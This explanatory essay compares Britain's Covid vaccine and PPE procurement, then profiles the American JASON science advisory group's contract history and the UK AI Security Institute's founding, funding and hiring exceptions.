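Britain had planned so little for a new virus that the government had to buy almost everything in a hurry once Covid-19 arrived. A small temporary unit, the Vaccine Taskforce, ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and the vaccines became the government's best-known success of the pandemic. A much larger team in the health department bought personal protective equipment (PPE), the masks, gowns, gloves and aprons worn by medical staff, and its purchases became a scandal. Both teams started in the spring of 2020, spent billions of pounds and could award contracts without competition because of the emergency.

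### The taskforce and its chair

Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, realised by the end of March that vaccines needed a dedicated team, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The taskforce started work in the business department in April. One of its expert advisers told the Inquiry that the taskforce at first seemed likely to become a "talking shop".

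In May 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham to chair the Vaccine Taskforce. She was a venture capitalist who had invested in drug developers for about three decades, and she took the job unpaid for six months. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) gives her remit as getting the population vaccinated as soon as practicable and helping to supply the rest of the world. Johnson also asked for enough vaccine manufacturing in Britain to cope with future pandemics.

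Bingham reported to Johnson, so she could take disputes between departments to the one person able to settle them. She could not spend public money herself. The taskforce's director general, a civil servant, was its senior responsible owner, and the permanent secretaries still had to account for the spending. The first director general, Nick Elliott, came from defence purchasing.

The rest of the team also combined people from industry with government staff. Clive Dix, who became Bingham's deputy, had run biotechnology companies, and Ian McCubbin had been a manufacturing executive at the drug company GSK. Madelaine McTernan, a former banker already working for the government, led the negotiations. Career officials wrote the business cases and managed the programme.

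A purchase of this size would normally need separate approvals from the department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The taskforce instead took its deals to a single panel of four ministers, one each from the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the business department and the health department. In July 2020 the Treasury also agreed a £5.2 billion business case for the whole programme, so the panel could judge each deal against money already set aside.

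### Seven bets

About 200 vaccines were in early development around the world. The taskforce's scientists and industry specialists first ruled out any that could not enter clinical trials in 2020, then studied the data on the rest. They chose several technologies in case one failed. The Vaccine Taskforce (2020) reported that it had put Pfizer ahead of Moderna because Moderna's doses might arrive up to four months later.

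| Vaccine | Technology | First order, million doses | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Harmless virus carrying a gene | 100 | Britain used about half and offered the rest to other countries |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | In use from December 2020; orders later reached 189 million |
| Moderna | mRNA | 17 | In use from April 2021 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus carrying a gene | 30 | Government cut the order to 20 million and donated it |
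| Novavax | Purified protein | 60 | Approved in February 2022; government cut the order to at most 16 million |
| Sanofi-GSK | Purified protein | 60 | Government cut the order to 7.5 million |
| Valneva | Whole killed virus | 60 | Government ended the contract in September 2021; approved in April 2022 |

The taskforce's business case put the chance of any single vaccine proving safe and effective at 5% to 10%. If seven vaccines each have a 10% chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one works is about 52%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 30%.

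The outcomes were linked, because six of the seven vaccines trained the immune system on the virus's spike protein alone. If that had been a poor target, all six would probably have failed. Suppose the approach had a 50% chance of being workable, and each vaccine had a 20% chance of succeeding if it was. Each vaccine would still have a 10% chance overall, but if all seven shared the risk, the chance that at least one worked would fall to about 40%. Buying Valneva's vaccine, which contained the whole virus, partly hedged against this risk.

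The National Audit Office reported in December 2020 that the taskforce had signed contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, of which about £914 million was payable in advance. Non-binding agreements covered another 90 million doses of two other vaccines. Giving everybody in Britain two doses would have taken about 134 million, so the taskforce had deliberately arranged to buy more than twice what the country could use. This was cheap insurance compared with the government's total Covid spending, which the Treasury's latest estimate puts at £385 billion.

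Three of the seven vaccines were in use by April 2021. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of three or more succeeding was about one in forty. Either the experts had been too pessimistic about this virus or the taskforce was very lucky, and probably both. On the taskforce's own optimistic estimate, there was nearly an even chance that all seven would fail. If they had, auditors might have spent years asking why a venture capitalist had helped to commit £914 million in advance payments to drug companies.

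The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on vaccines on 16 April 2026 and on procurement on 14 July (*Inquiry Module Reports*). In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett called vaccine development one of the pandemic's success stories and praised the taskforce's work. She cited a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023 among people aged 25 or older. She also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical trial networks and its medicines regulator. Most European countries used largely the same vaccines and started only a few weeks later, though their supplies grew more slowly in early 2021. The taskforce therefore helped mainly by getting doses to Britain earlier, which mattered a great deal during a winter wave.

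### Protective equipment and the priority lane

The health department set up its buying team, the PPE Cell, in March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of protective equipment. More than 15,000 suppliers offered to help. Between February and July the department spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items, which the National Audit Office calculated would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

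Well-connected suppliers wrote to ministers, MPs and senior officials instead of filling in a web form, and the people who passed on their offers kept asking for updates. Emily Lawson, a director at NHS England, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox, which became the High Priority Lane. Staff first called it the VIP lane. According to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), its organisers hoped to catch good offers quickly and stop the constant enquiries from disrupting everyone else.

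Referred suppliers were far more likely to win contracts:

| Source | Referred suppliers who won contracts | Other suppliers who won contracts |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2020 | 47 of 493 (9.5%) | 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) |
| Hallett, 2026 | 54 of 430 (12.6%) | 160 of 15,194 (1.1%) |

Officials have revised their own list several times. In October 2025 a health minister told Parliament that officials had found another company, Luxe Lifestyle, which brought the government's total to 52 (Smyth, 2025).

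The referred offers could have been better, so the gap does not prove favouritism. Officials who worked on the lane told Hallett that these offers were larger and more credible. The lane's contracts were larger on average, making up 31% of all contracts and 49% of their value. But only 11% of them were with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the other contracts, and the lane's average prices were higher for each type of equipment. After the department finished its checks in 2023, it recorded quality problems in 21 of the lane's 117 contracts (18%) and 19 of the other 257 (7%).

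The price comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because it does not account for differences in specification and delivery speed, and because the lane operated only from March to May, when buyers were most desperate. Still, contracts from referred offers used more middlemen and went wrong more often, which we would not expect if those offers had been so much better.

Staff on the VIP lane aimed to contact suppliers within 24 hours, gave each a caseworker and helped them to fix incomplete offers. Speed mattered because officials generally considered an offer stale after two weeks. The lane also had some of the most experienced buyers, which slowed progress on everyone else's offers. In one internal update in April, staff complained that VIP cases were getting in the way of more promising manufacturers. Nearly two-thirds of the people who referred successful suppliers to the lane had done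 no checks on them.

Fifteen of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts had a connection with the governing Conservative Party. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour opposition spokeswoman, referred about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all. Meller Designs, a fashion company whose owner was a friend of the minister Michael Gove and had donated to his leadership campaign, won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove said he had no influence over the awards. Hallett found no evidence of corruption in the final decisions on contracts, but concluded that the lane was inherently biased towards people connected to the government.

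### Write-offs and court rulings

In its accounts for 2020–21, the health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment that year. About £0.7 billion was for unusable goods, £2.6 billion for goods unsuitable for the health service and £0.75 billion for surplus stock. The department wrote off the remaining £4.7 billion because market prices fell after it bought the equipment.

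Hallett puts the total wasted across all four UK governments up to June 2022 at almost £10 billion out of £14.9 billion. "Wasted" is harsh for any part of that sum that reflects falling prices, because a hospital that needed masks in April 2020 could not wait until they were cheap again. The unusable and unsuitable goods are stronger evidence of bad buying.

Three High Court rulings dealt with how the department had bought the equipment. In one, in February 2021, a judge ruled that Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, had broken the law by failing to publish contract notices on time. Hancock later defended the department's approach at the inquiry, saying that saving lives came first and that it would deal with "any legal headaches later". In another, in January 2022, the court ruled that the priority lane had unlawfully failed to treat suppliers equally. But the judge thought the two companies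 at the centre of the case, PestFix and Ayanda Capital, would very probably have won their contracts anyway, and she left those contracts in place.

The third case concerned PPE Medpro, a company founded in May 2020. Michelle Mone, a Conservative peer, had recommended it to ministers, and her husband, Doug Barrowman, led the consortium behind it. The company won contracts worth about £200 million for masks and surgical gowns. The health service never used the 25 million gowns. On 1 October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million because the company had not shown that the gowns had undergone a validated sterilisation process. The company had moved to appoint administrators the day before, and it missed the payment deadline.

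Mone and Barrowman deny wrongdoing. The National Crime Agency has been investigating since 2021, and Hallett has withheld a chapter on the company to avoid prejudicing any trial. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition complains in *Covid 19 inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* (2026) that the government has taken only one supplier to court.

### Why speed worked better for vaccines

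The taskforce had specialists who could read early trial data and judge whether a factory was likely to deliver. By contrast, Andy Wood, who led the PPE buying team, told Hallett that he had no expertise in protective equipment, and his colleagues had to learn about it as they bought it. Ayanda Capital's contract, worth £252.5 million, included 50 million masks with ear loops, a feature an experienced buyer would have asked about. The department later decided not to give these masks to the health service because of doubts that they would fit tightly enough.

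Buying teams needed enough people as well as product knowledge. In Scotland, most of the health service's buying team had 15 or 20 years' experience in the NHS, but the official who ran the Scottish Government's PPE directorate still said the government had asked "too much" of "too few".

The number of suppliers may have mattered even more. The taskforce narrowed 200 candidates to seven and negotiated each deal individually. In the first weeks, the PPE Cell had only one or two people doing initial checks on British companies, and they could complete about 20 a day. At that rate, checking every supplier that eventually made an offer would have taken more than two years. With so many unknown companies to check, a minister's recommendation understandably looked like useful information.

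The taskforce also used personal connections. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had known Bingham for over 15 years when he offered to help, and that she had backed him to lead two biotech companies. But she had seen him do closely related work, whereas Gove could tell very little from his friendship with a fashion supplier about whether the supplier could find safe gowns. A recommendation is much more useful when the person giving it has seen the candidate's record and can judge it.

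Vaccines also had to pass an independent test before anybody received a dose outside a trial. Companies had to run large clinical trials, which were likely to expose a bad vaccine, and the medicines regulator had to approve the results. Officials usually couldn't examine protective equipment until it arrived in Britain, often after they had paid in advance, so they could end up with large stocks of bad gowns.

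The markets for vaccines and masks also differed. In the spring of 2020, vaccine developers needed money and early customers, so a government that acted quickly could get good terms. But every government already wanted masks, many of the factories were in China, and suppliers could raise their prices within hours. The Treasury tried to limit what buyers paid to 25% above the average price at the time. Because that average rose with the market, the limit could help buyers spot a supplier charging much more than the others, but not overcharging by all of them.

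Both teams bought too much, but the taskforce did so deliberately and could later reduce some of its orders. The PPE Cell had no system for tracking its shipments until May, so it kept buying without knowing what was on the way. By June it was on course to buy far more than the country needed. *Boardman Review of Government COVID 19 Procurement final report*, an official review from 2021, says the vaccine programme also succeeded because it reduced risk by expanding what already existed. Oxford's scientists, for example, had been working on a vaccine against another coronavirus, while nobody had an equivalent system for buying billions of gloves.

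Lawson's career suggests that the difference was not due to better people. She created the VIP mailbox in March 2020 and went on to run the health service's vaccination programme in England, which was a clear success. She had more time to prepare for that job, and someone else had already bought the vaccines.

Drug treatments for Covid are a closer comparison because the government bought them from the same industry in the same emergency. A lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a campaign group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that treatments had been the "poor relation" of vaccines, and that vaccines had received more priority, independence and money. He was not neutral, since his clients wanted better access to treatments. British researchers did identify the most valuable early treatment, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, but they did so through a clinical trial, not through government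 buying.

### Bingham's criticisms, and criticisms of Bingham

In a lecture at Oxford in November 2021, Bingham said that Whitehall badly lacked people with experience of science, industry, commerce and manufacturing. She complained that officials cared more about process than results, feared personal blame and treated companies with suspicion. She wanted the civil service to recruit more people with scientific and industrial backgrounds, but she praised the officials on her own team.

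In her Module 5 report, Hallett found that too few officials knew how to buy healthcare equipment in an emergency, and that their grasp of basic commercial principles was uneven. Gareth Rhys Williams, then the government's chief commercial officer, told her that the civil service had enough procurement expertise but that its staff were working day and night. His view has some support. When Downing Street told officials to "buy buy buy" rapid Covid tests within a day, they instead negotiated through a weekend and saved hundreds of millions of pounds. Whitehall evidently had some very good commercial people, including the taskforce's negotiators, but too few of them also knew the products they were buying.

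Bingham disliked officials' suspicion of companies, but it can also be useful. An official who worried about personal blame might have asked harder questions about a supplier founded a few weeks earlier. The taskforce could more safely trust companies because most of its suppliers had to satisfy a regulator and risked damaging their reputations.

Bingham herself faced objections because Johnson had chosen her without open competition, her husband was a Treasury minister, and her firm invested in drug companies. In November 2020 newspapers reported that she had discussed vaccines at a conference for American investors and that the taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations consultants. The government replied that officials had known about the talk and that it had revealed little that was not already public. Bingham said the consultants had helped recruit volunteers for trials.

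She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that officials had examined all her business interests before confirming her appointment, and that she had then left several boards. She said she had no involvement in investments in preventive vaccines. In her own assessment, the checks were "thorough and impressive". They were broader than the PPE Cell's form for new suppliers, which asked only about links to the health department and its agencies, so Ayanda Capital could truthfully declare no conflict even though one of its advisers had sat on a government trade board.

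The objection about open competition is harder to dismiss. The law allows departments to hire civil servants without the usual competition in defined circumstances, such as a short-term need (known as exception appointments). Bingham was not a civil servant, so those limits did not apply to her. Campaigners challenged several pandemic appointments in court. In February 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had neglected its duty to consider equality when it appointed Dido Harding and Mike Coupe to senior public health and testing posts, but it did not accept that the lack of open competition was itself unlawful. The ruling did not cover Bingham's appointment.

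A full competition in April 2020 could easily have delayed the taskforce by a month or more. But the government could have published a list of her interests and the reasons for its choice on her first day, then advertised for her successor while she served her six months, without delaying a vaccine.

### What the government kept

Bingham left in December 2020, as planned. Dix led the taskforce until April 2021, and Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, later became chair. The taskforce proposed a permanent National Vaccines Agency to maintain links between government and industry, in a paper the inquiry later published (Vaccine Taskforce, 2025). Ministers instead closed the taskforce in autumn 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over buying vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences took over its manufacturing work. In 2023 ministers used the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for a new taskforce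 on advanced AI.

The government had put over £405 million into vaccine manufacturing through the taskforce, with mixed results. Two existing factories, in Oxford and Wales, helped to supply the AstraZeneca vaccine. A planned national centre in Oxfordshire was not ready in time, and the government sold it in 2022. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites Dix's evidence about the Oxfordshire centre and about a failed attempt to have GSK make Covid vaccines in Britain. The American company Moderna has since agreed to a long-term partnership that includes a British factory, so Britain still has some capacity, though much of it depends on one supplier.

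Success in buying vaccines probably helped the career of McTernan, who became the taskforce's director general before she moved to the Defence Nuclear Organisation. The write-offs do not seem to have held back David Williams, who had approved PPE contracts as the health department's second permanent secretary. He became permanent secretary at the Ministry of Defence in April 2021, before the health department published the accounts that recorded the £8.7 billion loss, so whoever chose him could not have seen the final figures. A fair judgment of his record would also have had to allow for the market he was buying in.

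Hallett has recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and treatments. It would advise between emergencies, which the taskforce was never able to do. She also wants a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement, with yearly refresher courses, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The courses could help officials remember the emergency rules, but they are a poor substitute for regularly buying masks or running drug trials.

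## JASON, the American scientists who advise under contract

Hallett's proposed panel of pharmaceutical experts would advise Britain between emergencies. The United States has had scientists doing that kind of work since 1960. JASON is a self-governing group of scientists, most of them professors with security clearances, who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for government agencies. They have studied how to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake and how someone might use genetic engineering to make a deadlier microbe. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, named the group after the hero of the Greek myth. JASON belongs to no agency but depends on a government contract, and Pentagon officials have twice nearly shut it down by ending that contract.

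### Members, pay and questions

About 20 atomic physicists founded the group, and its members have chosen their successors ever since. JASON's management invites people with distinguished research who can obtain a clearance, and the agencies that pay for the studies have no vote. In Britain, by contrast, government advisers choose who attends SAGE. JASON members can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. In *JASON past, present, and future* (2011), the science writer Ann Finkbeiner reported that the incoming head, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, had belonged for 14 years, still less than the median length of membership. Roughly one hundred people had been members by the time of Finkbeiner's book *The Jasons*, and 11 of them had won Nobel prizes.

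In 2004 JASON paid members $850 a day, or $25,500 for six five-day weeks. They could have earned about ten times as much by consulting for industry. Finkbeiner found that they came for each other's company, for problems that were new to all of them, and out of concern for the country's security.

Agencies bring the questions, and JASON's head works with them to make each one specific enough to answer. The answers must be based on equations and scientific first principles, and the group does not advise on policy. In 2011, about 60% of the questions came from the Energy Department, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies. Members have occasionally chosen a subject themselves. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, several did so in 1967 because they were alarmed by a senior officer's remark about tossing in "a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. They wrote a secret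 report against the idea, and the government declassified the report in 2002.

### One contract for every study

An office in the Pentagon signs a contract, normally for five years, with MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government. Other agencies can place "task orders" under this contract, which orders no studies itself. Each task order is in effect a small contract for one study. An official explained this arrangement to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*.

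An agency that wants a study first agrees on the question with JASON. MITRE then prepares a proposal, and the agency places a task order and funds it. JASON's members, a few dozen professors, do the research, mostly at the summer session in La Jolla, California, and MITRE coordinates the final report. MITRE also books travel, handles clearances and maintains the secure rooms and computers needed for classified work, according to the Pentagon's latest description of the job in Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

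If the umbrella contract lapses, the Energy Department may have a question, the money and willing physicists, but no ready way to order the study. The incentives are also poor, because the Pentagon office that holds the contract has to manage it, while many of the studies go to other agencies. An official who lets it lapse avoids that work, and other agencies bear most of the loss.

### DARPA's three candidates

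For its first four decades, JASON's main sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative military technology. Late in 2001, DARPA insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. Members decided that the three did not meet the group's standards and refused. DARPA then cancelled its contract, worth $1.5 million of JASON's total budget of about $3.5 million. Most of the rest came from other agencies through the same contract, so JASON stood to lose that too.

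DARPA's spokesperson said that JASON was too oriented towards physics and could not adjust to the world after the cold war. "That's nonsense," Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, told Physics Today in *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), pointing to the biologists, chemists and computer scientists the group had admitted. Several members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA would not discuss the membership dispute, so little is known about its side. Its criticism was partly right, since physicists still made up half the group nine years later. But if DARPA was worried about the mix of subjects, it could have asked for more computer scientists without naming three candidates.

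Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the leaders of two House defence committees on 27 March 2002 asking them to fund JASON again. The Defense Secretary's office asked the research office above DARPA to assess whether JASON was worth keeping, and that office became its new sponsor. The new contract, signed on 10 May, was worth $3.3 million and ran to the end of the year. MITRE stayed on as manager, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON had kept the right to choose its members, but it still depended on a single Pentagon contract, and the new sponsor later dropped it.

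### The cancellation of 2019

In November 2018 the Pentagon began a routine competition for the next five-year contract. It collected bids and expected to announce a winner in mid-March. On 28 March 2019, three days before the old contract ran out, it cancelled the competition. Instead, it offered to pay for one study, under a contract that other agencies could not use.

The public learned of this on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty about it at a hearing. She ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which had JASON studies under way and was about to lose the group as outside reviewers. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) reported that she replied that she knew "something was going on" with the contract.

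The Pentagon said publicly that it no longer needed the group's advice, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. That might justify the Pentagon ordering fewer studies, but it does not explain why other agencies should lose the means of ordering theirs. The decision belonged to Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office refused to discuss it with Aftergood. Many people suspected hostility to independent advice, and Cooper noted that the navy had also recently closed a research advisory committee. Nobody has produced a document that shows what Griffin's motive was.

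Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, warned that the group might in effect disband after its spring meeting, according to International Business Times' *Will JASON group find new sponsors after Pentagon ends academics contract*. The NNSA then offered JASON a contract on 25 April. It would run for eight months from 1 June, and JASON had until 11 May to accept, Physics World reported. On 3 May members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote to the Pentagon asking for a permanent home for the group. In June the NNSA gave MITRE $5 million without competition for three JASON studies, including one on plutonium ageing (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). It later extended the arrangement by up to a year.

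In its yearly defence law of December 2019, Congress required the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2019) expected the under secretary for acquisition to manage it instead of Griffin's office. Congress also called for JASON to assess electronic warfare programmes and the options for replacing an old warhead, the W78. It wanted the group's advice "on an ongoing basis", including on "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in the following year's budget, but FAS (2020) reported that the House added $3 million for overheads. JASON now had a basis in law, like the EU's panel of AI experts, but it still needed a contract and funding.

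### Status in 2025 and 2026

JASON survived, and MITRE won the next umbrella contract, which covered 2025 and was due to expire on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon placed an order under it worth up to $7.0 million for the year from 1 March 2026, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts. In May the Pentagon asked which organisations might want to manage JASON next. The notice, posted in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives the membership as about 70 and limits the competition to research centres tied to the government or to universities, because the work has to be unbiased.

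A notice of that kind does not commit the Pentagon to award a contract. In 2019 it cancelled after it had already received bids. The March order runs six months past the old contract's expiry, so members should have had work into early 2027, but agencies would need an extension or a new umbrella contract to commission further studies.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would put JASON back under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office dropped it. The procurement record suggests that this office is already paying for JASON. The bill would also let the Pentagon arrange for agencies that routinely use JASON to pay a proportional share of its overheads, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. That would partly correct the bad incentive in the contract, though an unwilling under secretary could still let the contract lapse. The Senate's armed services committee reported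 the bill on 11 June, and on 1 July the Senate had no date to consider it, according to the Association of Old Crows' *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026).

### How long plutonium lasts

JASON's work on plutonium is an example of its advice. A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage. The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989, so it needs to know how long the old ones will work. Weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so only about 0.3% of it decays in a century. But each decay leaves helium behind and knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place, and the accumulated damage might change how the metal behaves when explosives crush it.

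Government planners had assumed that plutonium pits would last 45 to 60 years. Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories examined old pits, and also made samples with extra plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so that the samples aged about sixteen times as fast as the plutonium in a weapon. JASON reviewed their work in 2006 and concluded, in the unclassified summary of *Pit Lifetime*, that most types of pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that the laboratories had ways of dealing with the rest. The NNSA announced a more cautious minimum of 85 years for most types.

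The pit study's finding weakened one argument for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that the George W. Bush administration wanted. Congress refused to fund it at the end of 2007. Finkbeiner writes that one of JASON's stockpile studies helped to doom the warhead, but she does not say which. JASON had also reviewed the proposed warhead in 2007 and found that it needed more work before anyone could certify it without a nuclear test. Congress had other objections, including cost and the signal that a new warhead would send abroad. The pit study probably contributed to the decision, but it was not the only reason.

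JASON studied pit ageing again in 2019, during its rescue by the NNSA. The full study is classified. In a short public letter, the group complained that the government had given research on ageing too low a priority for a decade, and urged it to start making pits again as quickly as possible in case ageing proved to be a problem. Supporters of new pit factories have quoted the letter ever since, as opponents quoted the 2006 report. The Trump administration had already set a target in 2018 of at least 80 pits a year by 2030, so the letter did not start the programme.

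The clearest case of JASON's influence came in 1995, when it judged that the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons without testing them. In Finkbeiner's account, this allowed President Clinton to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. She also credits JASON with ending an army project for an electric rail gun, which members thought would need too many unlikely breakthroughs to fit on a tank.

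### Independence and its limits

Sponsors told Finkbeiner that JASON's members could be arrogant and naive, but were also objective and scientifically smart. Their careers are in universities, so an agency cannot promote or transfer them according to whether it likes their advice. In 2002 they gave up their main contract rather than accept three members, which is good evidence of their independence. Long-serving members also give agencies knowledge of past work that their own officials, who move on, may lack. This depends on attendance, though, and some members come for only part of the summer or skip a year.

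JASON chooses its own members, which has kept the group narrow. In 2002 all the members were tenured professors, and in 2011 only about 10% were women. JASON also thinks it cannot usefully do social science, which rules out many questions about terrorists. A group that judges candidates by academic distinction will also tend to miss engineers whose best work is owned by a company. DARPA's complaint is most persuasive on this last point.

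Letting the sponsor choose has its own risks. In September 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons, and named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both run defence contractors, among its directors. MITRE and the research and engineering office run this panel too. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, alleging conflicts of interest and an unbalanced membership, as MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026) reported. The groups also object to closed meetings and unpublished records, which are normal practice at JASON.

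Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011. Members argue that they are most useful on secret science, because small groups of cleared officials can lose touch with reality when nobody outside can review their work. But outsiders can't review JASON's classified work either, and its members have made mistakes. In 1966 they proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to stop North Vietnamese supplies moving south. The Pentagon built a version of it, but supplies continued to get through. Some of the secrecy has little to do with security. The Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

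JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, so its judgment has no equivalent of a procurement record. Sponsors can also ignore a study or never ask for one. They told Finkbeiner that they go to JASON only when they really want the answer, and one compared handing it an unworkable technology to throwing raw meat to a lion. An official who wants to protect a failing programme will therefore keep it away from the group. Congress can get round this by ordering the review itself, and it has sometimes refused to renew a programme's funding until JASON examined it.

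## The UK AI Security Institute

JASON's members go back to their universities when the summer ends. The British government has tried to keep its experts on advanced AI longer by making them civil servants. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, meaning the most capable AI systems available at a given time, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies often give the institute access to a model before they release it to the public. Many of its researchers would normally work at universities or for these companies, and the government has had to work around its usual recruitment and pay rules to hire them.

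### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. In May Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and later recalled them saying that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, traces the institute to this later meeting. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth wrote that September that the department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

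In November 2023, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that companies' own safety research had no common standard, and that national security tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold. It also argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better, which applies the intelligent-customer argument to regulation instead of purchasing.

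Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), because "security" suggests an attacker, while "safety" also covers systems that fail by themselves. The institute still studies loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction.

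In July 2026, on his first day as Prime Minister, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute since its launch. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, was created to run AI strategy from the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave in response to random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake". The Institute for Government estimates that a new department initially costs £15 million or more, and that lost productivity costs far more.

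One argument for the move is that a dangerous AI model could concern the defence, health and interior ministries at once, and Hallett argued after the pandemic that only the centre of government can settle disputes between ministries. The transfer was not quick, and in November the institute's website still listed it under the department that Burnham had abolished.

### Money and headcount

The Indian Express, which carried the same New York Times report, put the institute's government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for its American counterpart. The British figure has no stated period and probably covers several years, which would make the annual gap smaller.

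Published headcounts for 2026 range from about 100 to 250. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May. In June, *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for one of its two top jobs, gave a total of about 200 staff across research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. It also listed over 100 technical staff, so the newspaper probably counted only those. The highest figure, around 250, appeared that spring in *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advert that still used the old name, AI Safety Institute, and gave no breakdown. That total may have included contractors and secondees, which is more likely than a loss of 50 people between April and June.

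### Hiring with and without a competition

By law, departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. They advertise the post, compare the applicants against published criteria and choose the best. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, writes the detailed rules. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from competition if the needs of the civil service justify the exemption, or if the exemption allows someone to take part in a government employment scheme.

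The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). It wanted to hire people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued in its business case that the team's work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without a competition, as long as the type of role and the selection method stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report regularly on how it used the power. Once the Commission was satisfied, it raised the number of exceptions the department could make and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

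The Commission and the institute both call the pilot a success, but they have published little that outsiders could use to check this. The Commission publishes a list of the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above. Most of the institute's researchers hold lower grades, so the list probably omits them, and the Commission has not given a total.

Open competition exists to stop people in government from hiring their friends, as ministers did before the 1850s. Frontier AI safety is a small field in which many researchers know each other. A technical interview will screen out a friend who is incompetent, but it doesn't help a good researcher who never heard about the job. The arrangement is still stricter than the way Johnson chose Bingham, because a regulator sets the conditions beforehand and monitors the results.

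The institute also fills posts by ordinary competition, using tests quite unlike a typical Whitehall interview. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise at home, and then have two to four interviews. Candidates to lead a research team in summer 2026 had to spend 30 to 45 minutes presenting their plans for the team and then take questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*. The approach resembles the technical interviews at Naval Reactors.

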